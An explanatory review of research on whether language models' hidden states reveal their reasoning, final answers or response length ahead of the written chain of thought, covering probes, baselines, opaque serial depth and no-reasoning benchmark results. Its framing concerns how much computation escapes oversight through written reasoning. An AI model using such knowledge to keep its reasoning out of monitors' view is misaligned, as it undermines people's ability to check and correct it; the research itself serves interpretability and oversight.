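# How far ahead a language model's hidden states reveal its reasoning

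## Hidden states, probes and what counts as foresight

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes many numbers that the reader never sees. Researchers who study look-ahead, or foresight, try to measure how much information those numbers already contain about the text still to come. This matters most for models that reason in writing before they answer, because people use the written reasoning to check what a model is doing and sometimes to correct it. People who read only the words will learn the outcome late if the numbers contain it long before the words do.

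### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds two updates to each vector it receives. One update comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The other comes from a small feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector separately.

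A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, and its reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens in the experiments in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). At that length, one response has roughly 450,000 hidden states.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model then samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. A complete response generated this way is called a rollout. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can lead to different rollouts.

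Information can get from an early token to a later one through the text, because each sampled token is fed back into the model as input. It can also get there through attention, which gives later tokens access to earlier hidden states even when the model hasn't written down what they contain. But attention in each layer uses only the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a computation can take without passing through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the length of the longest such computation the model's opaque serial depth.

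### When does the reasoning happen?

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. For example, a model asked whether the digits 7 2 7 7 contain an even or an odd number of sevens might write, "7: one. 2: one. 7: two. 7: three. So odd." This chain has 19 tokens, counting each word, digit and punctuation mark as one token.

Writing the steps helps because one pass through the layers has a fixed depth, and the text carries intermediate results into the next pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives this explanation, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a version of it. On serial tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before, replacing the written steps with filler lowers a transformer's accuracy to what a shallow computation can reach, which is chance on the most serial tasks.

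In other studies, however, researchers have cut chains of thought short or planted errors in them, and the models often gave the same answer anyway. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises these results. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could predict from hidden states whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens.

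These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the proofs cover tasks too deep for one pass, and many questions are not that deep. It remains open whether the model, in a given chain, works out the steps as it writes them or writes down something that an earlier hidden state already contained.

### Probes and lenses

Researchers train probes to test what hidden states reveal about the rest of a rollout. They let a model produce many rollouts, store the hidden states, and pair each state with a fact about what came later in the same rollout. A probe is a function fitted to these pairs while the language model stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies softmax to get a probability for each possible label. Researchers then score the probe on rollouts it did not train on. If it scores better than one could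 without the hidden state, the fact is decodable from that state.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which token the model would predict next if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may hold information in a format that the output matrix does not fit. A tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained conversion at each layer. Both lenses concern the next token, so on their own they provide little evidence about foresight. Tele-Lens, the probe in the central experiment by Xu and colleagues, extends the idea to later tokens. A small trained network converts the hidden state before it reaches the output matrix, and an extra input specifies how far ahead to predict.

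### What "the future" can mean

Suppose the model counting sevens has just written the token "2". A probe could use the model's hidden state to predict the exact token at some offset, meaning the number of tokens ahead. Offset 1 is the colon, which the model is about to produce anyway. Offset 2 is "one" and offset 6 is "two". Exact tokens are hard to predict, partly because they have not been sampled yet, and the randomness of sampling limits how accurate any probe can be. Xu and colleagues therefore use top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true token is among the probe's five most likely guesses.

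The final answer, "odd", is at offset 13 here, but a probe for the final answer does not require the word's position. It classifies the hidden state into one of a few possible answers, such as even or odd, or the options of a multiple-choice question.

A third target is the length of the reasoning, which a model with a complete plan should be able to anticipate. But a probe can sometimes predict length even when the model has no plan. In the example, every digit takes four tokens and the conclusion takes three, so the number of digits in the question determines the length exactly. Xu and colleagues encountered the same shortcut. Their length probes did well on a similar digit-counting task, where longer inputs mean longer chains, and poorly on most tasks without such a link.

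Some probes target coarse properties of the coming output, such as whether the model will use a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the last hidden state before generation had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. But the label was whether the model failed the task without tools, which is closer to the difficulty of the question than to a decision by the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead probed for the tool call itself.

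Probe targets differ widely in how much information a hidden state must contain to predict them. A yes-or-no property requires at most one bit, while picking one token out of GPT-2's vocabulary can require nearly sixteen. A state can easily contain enough information for the first but not the second, so one probe may predict a tool call hundreds of tokens early while another probe on the same model fails to predict the exact token at offset 8.

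### Why a score needs a baseline

A probe's accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing what a guesser without the hidden state would score. In the 19-token chain above, someone who always guessed the five most common tokens (the full stop, the colon, "7", "one" and any one other) would be right 15 times out of 19, a top-5 accuracy of 79%. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can distort a result.

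| Offset | Probe's top-5 accuracy | Token frequencies alone | Gain from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 38% | 57 points |
| 2 | 70% | 38% | 32 points |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 8 | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

In the last row, two tokens in five are predicted correctly eight tokens ahead, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from some tokens being common everywhere. Without the third column, it would look like foresight. Something similar happens with real models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three models' continuations of general text and compared them with a frequency baseline. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at offset 8 the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer.

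The right baseline depends on the target. With K possible answers, blind guessing has an accuracy of 1/K. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, also predict which wrong candidate a chain will mention next. They set the baseline for that task at 1/(K−1), because a probe that had learned only to exclude the right answer would score that much.

A stricter test compares the probe with a predictor given only the visible text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for the model's decision scored an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, which is weak evidence of foresight because the text alone gave 0.631. The probe reached 0.976 at the very end of the reasoning, but by then the hidden state may simply reflect an explanation the model has just written.

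The model computes each hidden state only from the preceding tokens, so a sufficiently powerful reader of the text could, in principle, recompute all the information the hidden state holds. A probe can show that the model has already computed some of this information and left it in an accessible form. How impressive that looks depends on how strong a text reader the researchers chose as the baseline.

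### Is it the probe or the state?

A powerful probe may work out the answer itself or memorise it, instead of reading it from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity.

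A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It was only 0.1 points better on the real task and could learn almost any labels, so its high score was poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe improved selectivity considerably, but dropout, then the most popular remedy, did not consistently help.

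Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, apply control tasks to written reasoning. They also test each probe only on questions whose chains it was not trained on, because hidden states from the same chain closely resemble each other. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid supervised probes. They compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measure how much the code for one stretch of text reduces uncertainty about the code for another. The resulting numbers can be compared only within one setting.

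When a weak probe scores low, the information may be absent, or it may be in a form that the probe cannot extract. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing, which weakens any argument from failed probes that a model has no foresight.

### Decodable, prepared, used

A probe that passes all these tests shows that information about the future can be decoded, but not that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, yet the task requires no plan. The colons in the chain about sevens can also be predicted without one.

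A stronger claim is that the model computed the information because later tokens would need it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. It can arise because an error in predicting token 50 also adjusts what the network computes at token 40, so training can favour computation at token 40 that doesn't help predict token 41. In their rival explanation, breadcrumbs, the features most useful for predicting the next token happen to be the same ones that help with later tokens, so hidden states carry information useful for later tokens even though the model didn't compute it for that purpose.

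A still stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the later text to match. A probe cannot show this, because later layers may never use what the probe finds. Testing the claim requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Researchers disagree about what effect the intervention must show. Ma and Rui require the replacement to redirect a couplet towards a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also require the planned word to shape the words before it, as when a coming "accountant" leads a model to write "an" and not "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly classes a feature as improvisation if it encodes a future word but takes effect only just before that word. The claims do not strictly build on one another, because later tokens can also use breadcrumbs.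 Proof that a model uses look-ahead information therefore does not establish that the model prepared it for later use.

There are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that foresight is short. Xu and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly support the next local step, with at best a vague gist of the answer early on. The second is that much is settled early and the written reasoning often follows a choice already made, as Esakkiraja and colleagues found for tool calls. The third is that look-ahead, however far it reaches, is largely a by-product of training, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. The views differ on whether the model has decided on an answer when a probe can read it, whether the model uses the future words that a probe can read, and whether the point at which probes fail reflects a limit of the model, the probe or the task.

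## The case that models see only a few tokens ahead

According to the first view, a hidden state holds little more than what the model needs for its next small step, so the model develops its reasoning only as it writes. That would explain why models can need written steps even when probes find early signs of the outcome.

The fullest evidence comes from an experiment that Xu, Yu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Their preprint, *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026), gives the full method and results. They reason that if a model had a precise plan early in its chain, a probe should be able to recover parts of it: the upcoming tokens, the final answer and the length of the reasoning. They looked for all three in the same rollouts, on twelve tasks, whereas most earlier studies had stayed within one kind of task.

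### How Tele-Lens works

Take one token in a chain and one layer of the model. The hidden state there, *h*, is a vector of 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B. To predict the token δ places ahead, Tele-Lens adds to *h* a trained vector *e*(δ), one for each offset from 1 to 8. It multiplies the sum by a matrix *A*, which squeezes the 5,120 numbers into 256. Next it applies GeLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix, *B*, expands the 256 numbers back to 5,120. The result has the shape of an ordinary hidden state, so the model's own output matrix, *L*, can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

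*h′* = GeLU((*h* + *e*(δ)) *A*) *B*

*p* = softmax(*h′* *L*)

Training changes only *A*, *B* and the offset vectors, about 2.7 million numbers per layer in Qwen3-32B. The output matrix, which has hundreds of millions more, stays frozen. For the final answer, Xu and colleagues drop the offset vector and train the probe to predict the token that stands for the answer. For the length, they replace the output matrix with a layer that outputs a single number. They train a separate probe for each pair of layer and target, and use that probe for all twelve tasks.

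The narrow middle, with 256 numbers, limits how much a probe can memorise or compute on its own, but it also makes Tele-Lens a fairly weak probe. Multiplying out the bracket in the formula gives *hA* + *e*(δ)*A*, so the offset adds the same 256 numbers whatever the hidden state contains. Without GeLU, the offset would only raise or lower each token's score by a fixed amount, and the hidden state would contribute the same to a prediction of the next token as to a prediction of the eighth. Any difference in what the probe can read from the hidden state at different offsets therefore depends on which of the 256 numbers GeLU lets through. Using a separate probe for each of the eight offsets might reveal more.

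Tele-Lens also reads one hidden state at a time, while the model can use attention to read all the earlier ones. The model therefore doesn't have to copy information into the current state if it can retrieve it from earlier states later. The probe would miss a plan spread over many positions, so a low score is direct evidence about one state but only indirect evidence about the whole network.

### Twelve tasks and two models

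Three of the tasks consist of explicit steps and use problems that Xu and colleagues generated. In Parity, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence of 5 to 100 digits. In Cycle, it receives a shuffled list of up to 100 arrows between labelled points, which form either one loop or two loops of equal size, and must determine whether one point leads to another. In Subsum, it must find the largest sum obtainable from a list of numbers without using two adjacent numbers, and give only the last digit.

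In a second group of tasks, the steps are implicit in the problem. Three of these tasks are sets of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, from easiest to hardest), and two test logical reasoning. MuSR uses long stories, and Zebra uses puzzles about who lives in which house. The remaining four tasks mostly test knowledge or reading. CSQA has commonsense questions, MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, QuALITY has questions about stories and articles, and GPQA has expert-level science questions.

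The experiment used Qwen3-32B as Alibaba released it and a second model that Xu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is smaller and older and has no built-in reasoning mode. They used reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the same tasks, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The trained model's chains averaged about 1,300 characters, against more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. The table gives both models' accuracy on seven of the tasks.

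| Task | Chance | Qwen3-32B, no written reasoning | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Trained 7B model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | 98.3% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Subsum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Zebra | 16.7% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| CSQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| MMLU | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 78.5% |

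Xu and colleagues assume that the trained model gives an upper bound on planning, because it reasons more stably and decisively than a general-purpose model. But the training rewarded format and correct answers, and nothing in the reward favoured computing things early. The training certainly made the text shorter and more regular, and such text is easier to predict even if the model has no plan.

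### The next eight tokens

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the tokens 1 to 8 positions ahead and scored them by top-5 accuracy. In the trained model's last layer, accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens and kept falling further ahead. It fell fastest on tasks that depend on knowledge and language, such as MMLU and GPQA, and much more slowly on Parity and Cycle. Accuracy was lower for Qwen3-32B on every task and dropped most on the highly structured ones.

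Even this modest result overstates the look-ahead, because offset 1 is the ordinary next token, which the output matrix could predict without a probe. Only one token beyond that is above the 50% line.

The long horizon on Parity and Cycle probably comes more from fixed wording than from planning. The trained 7B model works through a Parity problem in one repetitive pattern. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B begins with "Okay, let's see", copies out the digits, checks its copy, numbers the positions, counts, and then counts again in a different format. Both models must do the same counting, but only the one with the formulaic text keeps its accuracy at larger offsets. The comparison is confounded because the models also differ in size and generation.

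Xu and colleagues don't show a frequency baseline next to this result, which makes foresight look longer than it is. Including one would strengthen the case for a short horizon, because it would reduce the gain on every task, probably most on Parity, where a handful of tokens recur in every line.

The randomness of sampling, however, can make hidden states seem to reveal less about later reasoning than they do. A hidden state could contain the whole argument of the next sentence and still predict its sixth word poorly, because many wordings would serve equally well. The steep fall in scores on MMLU and GPQA partly reflects how freely those chains can vary, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate the best score any predictor could reach.

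Eight tokens is also a short stretch of reasoning. One line from the trained model's solution to a Cycle problem reads "2. v_402 -> v_361". If each digit, letter and symbol is a token, the line has 13 tokens, and the first digit of the new point comes ten tokens after the start of the line. From the start of the line, a probe that stops at offset 8 can't test whether the model already has the result of that step. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's ability to predict exact wording fades within a fraction of a step on such tasks. It doesn't show whether information about the content of the next step fades equally fast, though the probes for the final answer come closer to testing that.

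### The final answer

Parity is the clearest example of a short horizon for the answer. Take the digits 7 2 7 7 again, and ask whether the number of sevens is even or odd. Suppose the model has written "7: one. 2: one. 7: two." The running count is in the model's text, and the one remaining digit is in the question. To compute the answer at this point, the model would only need to look up that digit and switch from even to odd.

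Xu and colleagues recorded the average probability their probe assigned to the final answer just after the model counted each of the last few digits. Chance is 0.50.

| Point in the chain | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits left to count | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Two digits left | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit left | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last digit counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

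With one digit left, the probe predicted the parity of the final count no better than chance, scoring close to 0.50. The counted digit is common in these problems, making up 18 of the 41 digits in one printed example and 9 of the 14 in another, so the last digit often changes the parity. A probe would therefore score about 0.50 if the hidden states held only the running count. Most likely, neither model had yet combined that count with the last digit. A weak probe is a less plausible explanation here than elsewhere, because the same probe read the answer easily one digit later.

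The jump to 0.97 isn't strong evidence of foresight either. By that point the text contains the full count, so anyone reading it could give the answer. The model is also about to write "even" or "odd", and a probe can detect a word just before it appears, whether or not it's the model's final answer.

On Cycle, the answer also became readable only after the chain had traced a complete path or loop. In the printed examples from mathematics and logic, confident readings were few and tended to come near the end. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the problems originally had no answer options. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write four wrong options for each problem, then trained the probe to predict the letter of the chosen option. In one GSM8K problem about roofing three houses, the answer is 100 cases of shingles, which is option D. A hidden state could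 contain "100" long before the model had matched it to a letter, and the probe would miss it. Parity and Cycle don't have this problem because their answers are words such as "even" and "YES".

On CSQA, by contrast, which tests knowledge, the probe's accuracy rose well above chance within the first few tokens of the chain, before the model had written any argument. Many MMLU questions also gave an early signal. So on knowledge questions a hidden state can carry information about an answer hundreds of tokens away, which contradicts a strict version of the view that models see only a few tokens ahead.

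Xu and colleagues defend a looser version of this claim, in which the early signal is a vague gist rather than the result of a finished plan. They compared the probe's best accuracy in the opening tokens with the same model's accuracy when it answered directly, with its reasoning mode off. The probe did worse on almost all tasks. They argue that if the model had already planned its way to the answer, the probe should have been at least as accurate as the model's direct answers.

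However, the comparison favours direct answering. A model that must answer at once uses its whole computation at that position to produce the answer. At the start of a chain, it only needs to produce a word like "Okay" next, and it doesn't have to put the answer into a form that a small probe can read. The two scores also measure slightly different things, because Xu and colleagues trained the probe to predict the answer the model would end up giving, right or wrong. Their result counts against a precise early solution, but it doesn't exclude an early leaning that the rest of the chain then follows. The gist is still useful, since Xu and colleagues used it to let easy questions skip the reasoning, and used similar readings along the chain to estimate the chain's reliability.

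### The length of the reasoning

On most tasks, the length the probe predicted from early hidden states was only loosely related to the actual length, in both the trained model and Qwen3-32B.

Parity and Subsum were exceptions, probably only because longer questions in those tasks mean longer chains. In Cycle, the chain starts at one point and follows the arrows until it reaches the other point or has gone round the loop. One printed chain takes 31 steps to reach its target. The number of arrows in the question does not determine how far apart the two points are, so the probe could not rely on question length, and it failed.

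The length probe's failure on Cycle is not fully independent of the other results. The only way to find the distance between two points in a shuffled list is to follow the arrows, which is the task itself, so a hidden state that revealed the length of a successful search would also reveal the answer. The failure therefore confirms, in a different way, that the model has not solved the problem before it starts writing.

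A failed length prediction is weaker evidence on the other tasks. Qwen3-32B often rechecks its work, and how many times it does so can depend on which words it happens to sample. A model could have settled on a method even if its hidden states don't determine how many tokens the method will take.

### Why fixed depth favours short foresight

The fixed number of layers gives a theoretical reason to expect these results. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, no hidden state at the start of the chain can hold the answer, because the model cannot have computed it yet.

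Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this exact by treating the network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path, regardless of how many run side by side. Adding *T* numbers takes only about log₂ *T* rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Attention over a long text therefore adds little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they calculate that the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens. This limit rises by only 20 when the text doubles in length, and it is 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts.

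A chain of 7,000 tokens allows up to 7,000 full passes through the model, one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently are too serial for any low-depth circuit. One of them is finding the best course of action when actions have random outcomes.

The limits are generous, however. They are only upper bounds, and they count elementary operations rather than steps of reasoning. Nobody knows how many useful steps a trained model can fit into 11,662 operations, so the theory settles what happens on very long serial problems but not on ordinary ones.

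It also doesn't explain the failures on Parity. Qwen3-32B scores at chance when it answers without written reasoning, and Xu and colleagues read this as support for limits on what transformers can express, but Parity needs little depth. A network can mark each matching digit with a one, combine the marks in pairs, keep only whether each pair's total is even or odd, and repeat. Seven rounds are enough for 100 digits, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) hand-built a small transformer that solves the problem exactly.

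But training rarely finds such a solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to the fact that changing any single digit can flip the answer. On long inputs, small changes to the parameters spoil a solution that computes such a sensitive function, and gradual training tends to settle on other parameter settings. Cycle is probably similar at the sizes Xu and colleagues used. Given a list of where each arrow leads, a network could compute where two arrows in a row lead, then four, then eight, covering 100 arrows in seven doublings.

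The short horizons on Parity and Cycle seem to reflect what two Qwen models learned, not a limit on what transformers can express, which no amount of training would remove. If so, the short horizons are specific to those two models, and better training or more data could lengthen them without adding layers.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers can test how firm the limit is by having models answer immediately. But *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* points out that a model runs ten forward passes to write a ten-token answer, so the strictest tests accept only a single token.

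The results of *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) fit the short-foresight view well. The paper tests models built to return a decision after one pass, using 738 items from real tasks. The models came close to their best accuracy on items that need no intermediate steps. They made most of their errors on the remaining items, where models with 27 billion parameters got 62 to 70% right and smaller ones 53 to 60%. Building the decision model on a network already trained to reason made no difference. One 9-billion-parameter model reached 90.1% accuracy from either starting point, so what a model learns from reasoning training apparently improves its answers only when it writes.

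Measurements of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, fit this view only in part. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, reports Astra's scores on 37 benchmarks when it was instructed to give its final answer as the first token. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. On a lookup task with a chain of up to ten steps, each depending on the previous result, Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Astra also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on questions about cause and effect (100% against 44%) and on a set of competition mathematics problems (77% against 39%). Other serial tasks remained hard for Astra, which solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a related kind of number grid.

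The post converts these scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. It estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. *Think Fast*, the paper that assembled the benchmarks, had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Astra's figure is uncertain because the model scored nearly full marks on ten benchmarks, and the set contains too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. To get a usable curve, the post adds ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would score zero on them. This lowers the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. Leaving out the benchmarks with nearly full marks gives 9 minutes instead. The raw scores don't depend on these adjustments, and they show a large rise in what a model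 can do before it writes anything.

Greater depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth in open-weight models largely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's present models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If that is right, much of the improvement came from using a similar depth better, as we would expect if learning was the earlier limit. The fixed-depth argument would be much weaker only for a different kind of architecture. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of full-bandwidth transformers, which pass internal vectors from one token's computation to the next without going through text.

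Appending meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 500, to each question also raised Astra's score on the competition mathematics problems by 12 points. The model processes these tokens in parallel, so they add almost no serial depth, but they give it 500 more positions at which to compute. The effect varied, and on one set of strategy questions most lengths of filler lowered the score. Where filler helps, the model must be doing useful work in the hidden states of tokens unrelated to the problem, and a probe that reads one state at a time could easily miss work spread across many of them.

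Xu and colleagues' measurements still hold. Qwen3-32B could not do Parity or Cycle in one pass, and its hidden states lacked the answer until it had written out the steps that produced it. But a model that can chain ten lookups in one pass could have the answer to such a problem before it writes the first word of its reasoning. It might still compute the answer only step by step when it can write the steps out. Training a probe like Tele-Lens on Astra's hidden states would test this, but OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so researchers outside the company cannot do it.

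## The case that much is settled before the reasoning is written

A model may have fixed important features of its response by the time it finishes reading the prompt. On this view, the written reasoning mostly fills in details or justifies a choice the model has already made. Experiments supporting this view usually probe the last hidden state before the first reasoning token. Whatever a probe finds there can't come from the written reasoning, because the model hasn't written any yet.

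Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state the view in its most general form in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They say that a model plans its response if a probe on the prompt's hidden states can predict a property of the whole response that the first token doesn't reveal.

However, a solution's general properties reveal much less than its steps do. In one of their problems, a farmer has 60 mango trees and five fewer coconut trees than half that number, and the task is to find the total. The steps give 30, 25 and 85. The solution also has coarse properties: it takes three steps, it is short, and a good model will probably get it right. A hidden state could contain these properties without containing any of the three numbers. A person could also guess the properties from the wording of the problem, so the choice of baseline for a probe matters a great deal.

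### Length, steps and content

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the other four were their base models, which had not been trained as assistants. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. For length and number of steps, the table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship.

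| Group | Property of the response | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Length in tokens | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| Structure | Number of steps in a GSM8K solution | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| Content | Which of four animals enters a story | Above chance (25%) | Above chance |
| Content | Which of five options the model picks | Above chance (20%) | Above chance |
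| Behaviour | Whether the chosen answer is correct | Above chance (50%) | Above chance |
| Behaviour | Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Above chance (50%) | Above chance |

The probes also worked on datasets they were not trained on, though less well. For the chat models, the correlation for length fell to between 0.47 and 0.64. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions.

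But these experiments compare the results only with random guessing. One prompt asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and it's clear from the question alone that the answer will take several paragraphs. The transfer between datasets doesn't remove this problem, because requests for explanations get long answers in every dataset. Dong and colleagues did prevent a different shortcut, in which the first word of a response reveals its ending. They told the models to explain before choosing an option and discarded responses that began with the answer.

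The explanation and the story continuation that introduced the animal were each only one short sentence, though, so the content probes predicted about a sentence ahead. That is more than eight tokens but much less than a typical chain of thought. Some of the training examples also came from partly written responses, cut off several tokens before the key word. If the test scores include such examples, they partly reflect text that the model had already written.

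*Scout Before You Route* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the length of a response depends largely on the question. It uses the hidden states of one small model, taken after that model has read the prompt, to predict how many tokens other models will write. Its probe predicted length better than every other pre-generation method in the comparison, including several based on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a passage. The small model's hidden states can't contain another model's plan, so the probe must be predicting length from what they encode about the question.

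This helps explain why Xu and colleagues found so little foresight about length. They measured length within one task at a time, where the questions are similar. Dong and colleagues measured it across general requests, where a probe can score well by distinguishing requests for essays from requests for facts. The step counts on GSM8K are harder to explain this way, because they come from a single task. But the counts only go up to eight, and a problem that mentions more quantities usually takes more steps.

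Researchers have also tested whether hidden states reveal how much of a chain is left once the model has started writing. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided chains on mathematics problems into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which tenth a token came from. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the probes were right about 29% of the time, against 10% by chance. The best result was 36%, on Qwen3-4B. On chains of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any in the training data, accuracy fell to about 13% for DeepScaleR and at best 21% for Qwen3-4B.

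If a probe could measure a model's exact progress, it would also reveal the total length, since a model that is 1,000 tokens in and 10% finished will write 10,000. But one can estimate progress without foresight by dividing the number of tokens so far by the average length of a chain. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tried this on chains from three sets of mathematics problems. For DeepScaleR's shorter chains, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points on average, and the simple estimate by 18.5. On the long chains the two were about equally poor, at 32.0 and 31.7. Probes on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B remained clearly more accurate than the simple estimate on long chains (15.0 against 22.2), but there were only 30 of these chains.

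Sampling doesn't seem to be the main reason for the probes' errors. When the researchers let a model continue eight times from the same point, differences in length changed the true progress by only 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The remaining length is therefore more predictable than the probes' accuracy suggests.

### Whether the reasoning will succeed

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used a tougher baseline in *Knowing Before Saying*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems from three collections, AQuA (algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competitions), and kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that guessing would score 50%. They then trained a probe to predict from the prompt's last hidden state whether the solution would be right. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, an older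 and much smaller language model that saw only the prompt's text.

| Model and problems | BERT, text only | Probe on hidden state | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 7.3 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 3.0 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 1.6 |

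The probe scored higher than BERT in every comparison, but BERT achieved about three quarters of the probe's average gain over guessing. Each test set had 1,000 problems, so random variation in a single score is about 1.5 points, and the smallest gaps could be noise. BERT also handles mathematical text poorly. A model with 8 billion parameters can probably distinguish hard problems from easy ones better than BERT can, and that alone could produce the remaining gap, even if the model has no plan for a solution.

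Another result from the same experiments supports this reading. On the Olympiad problems, the probe for Llama was as accurate before the first token (76.4%) as after the last one (75.9%). But when Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through its reasoning and asked for the answer, it gave the answer it would eventually have reached in only 28 cases out of 100. The interruption was a crude test, since the figure was just 57 even when 99% of the reasoning was finished. Still, being able to predict success doesn't mean that the model has the answer ready.

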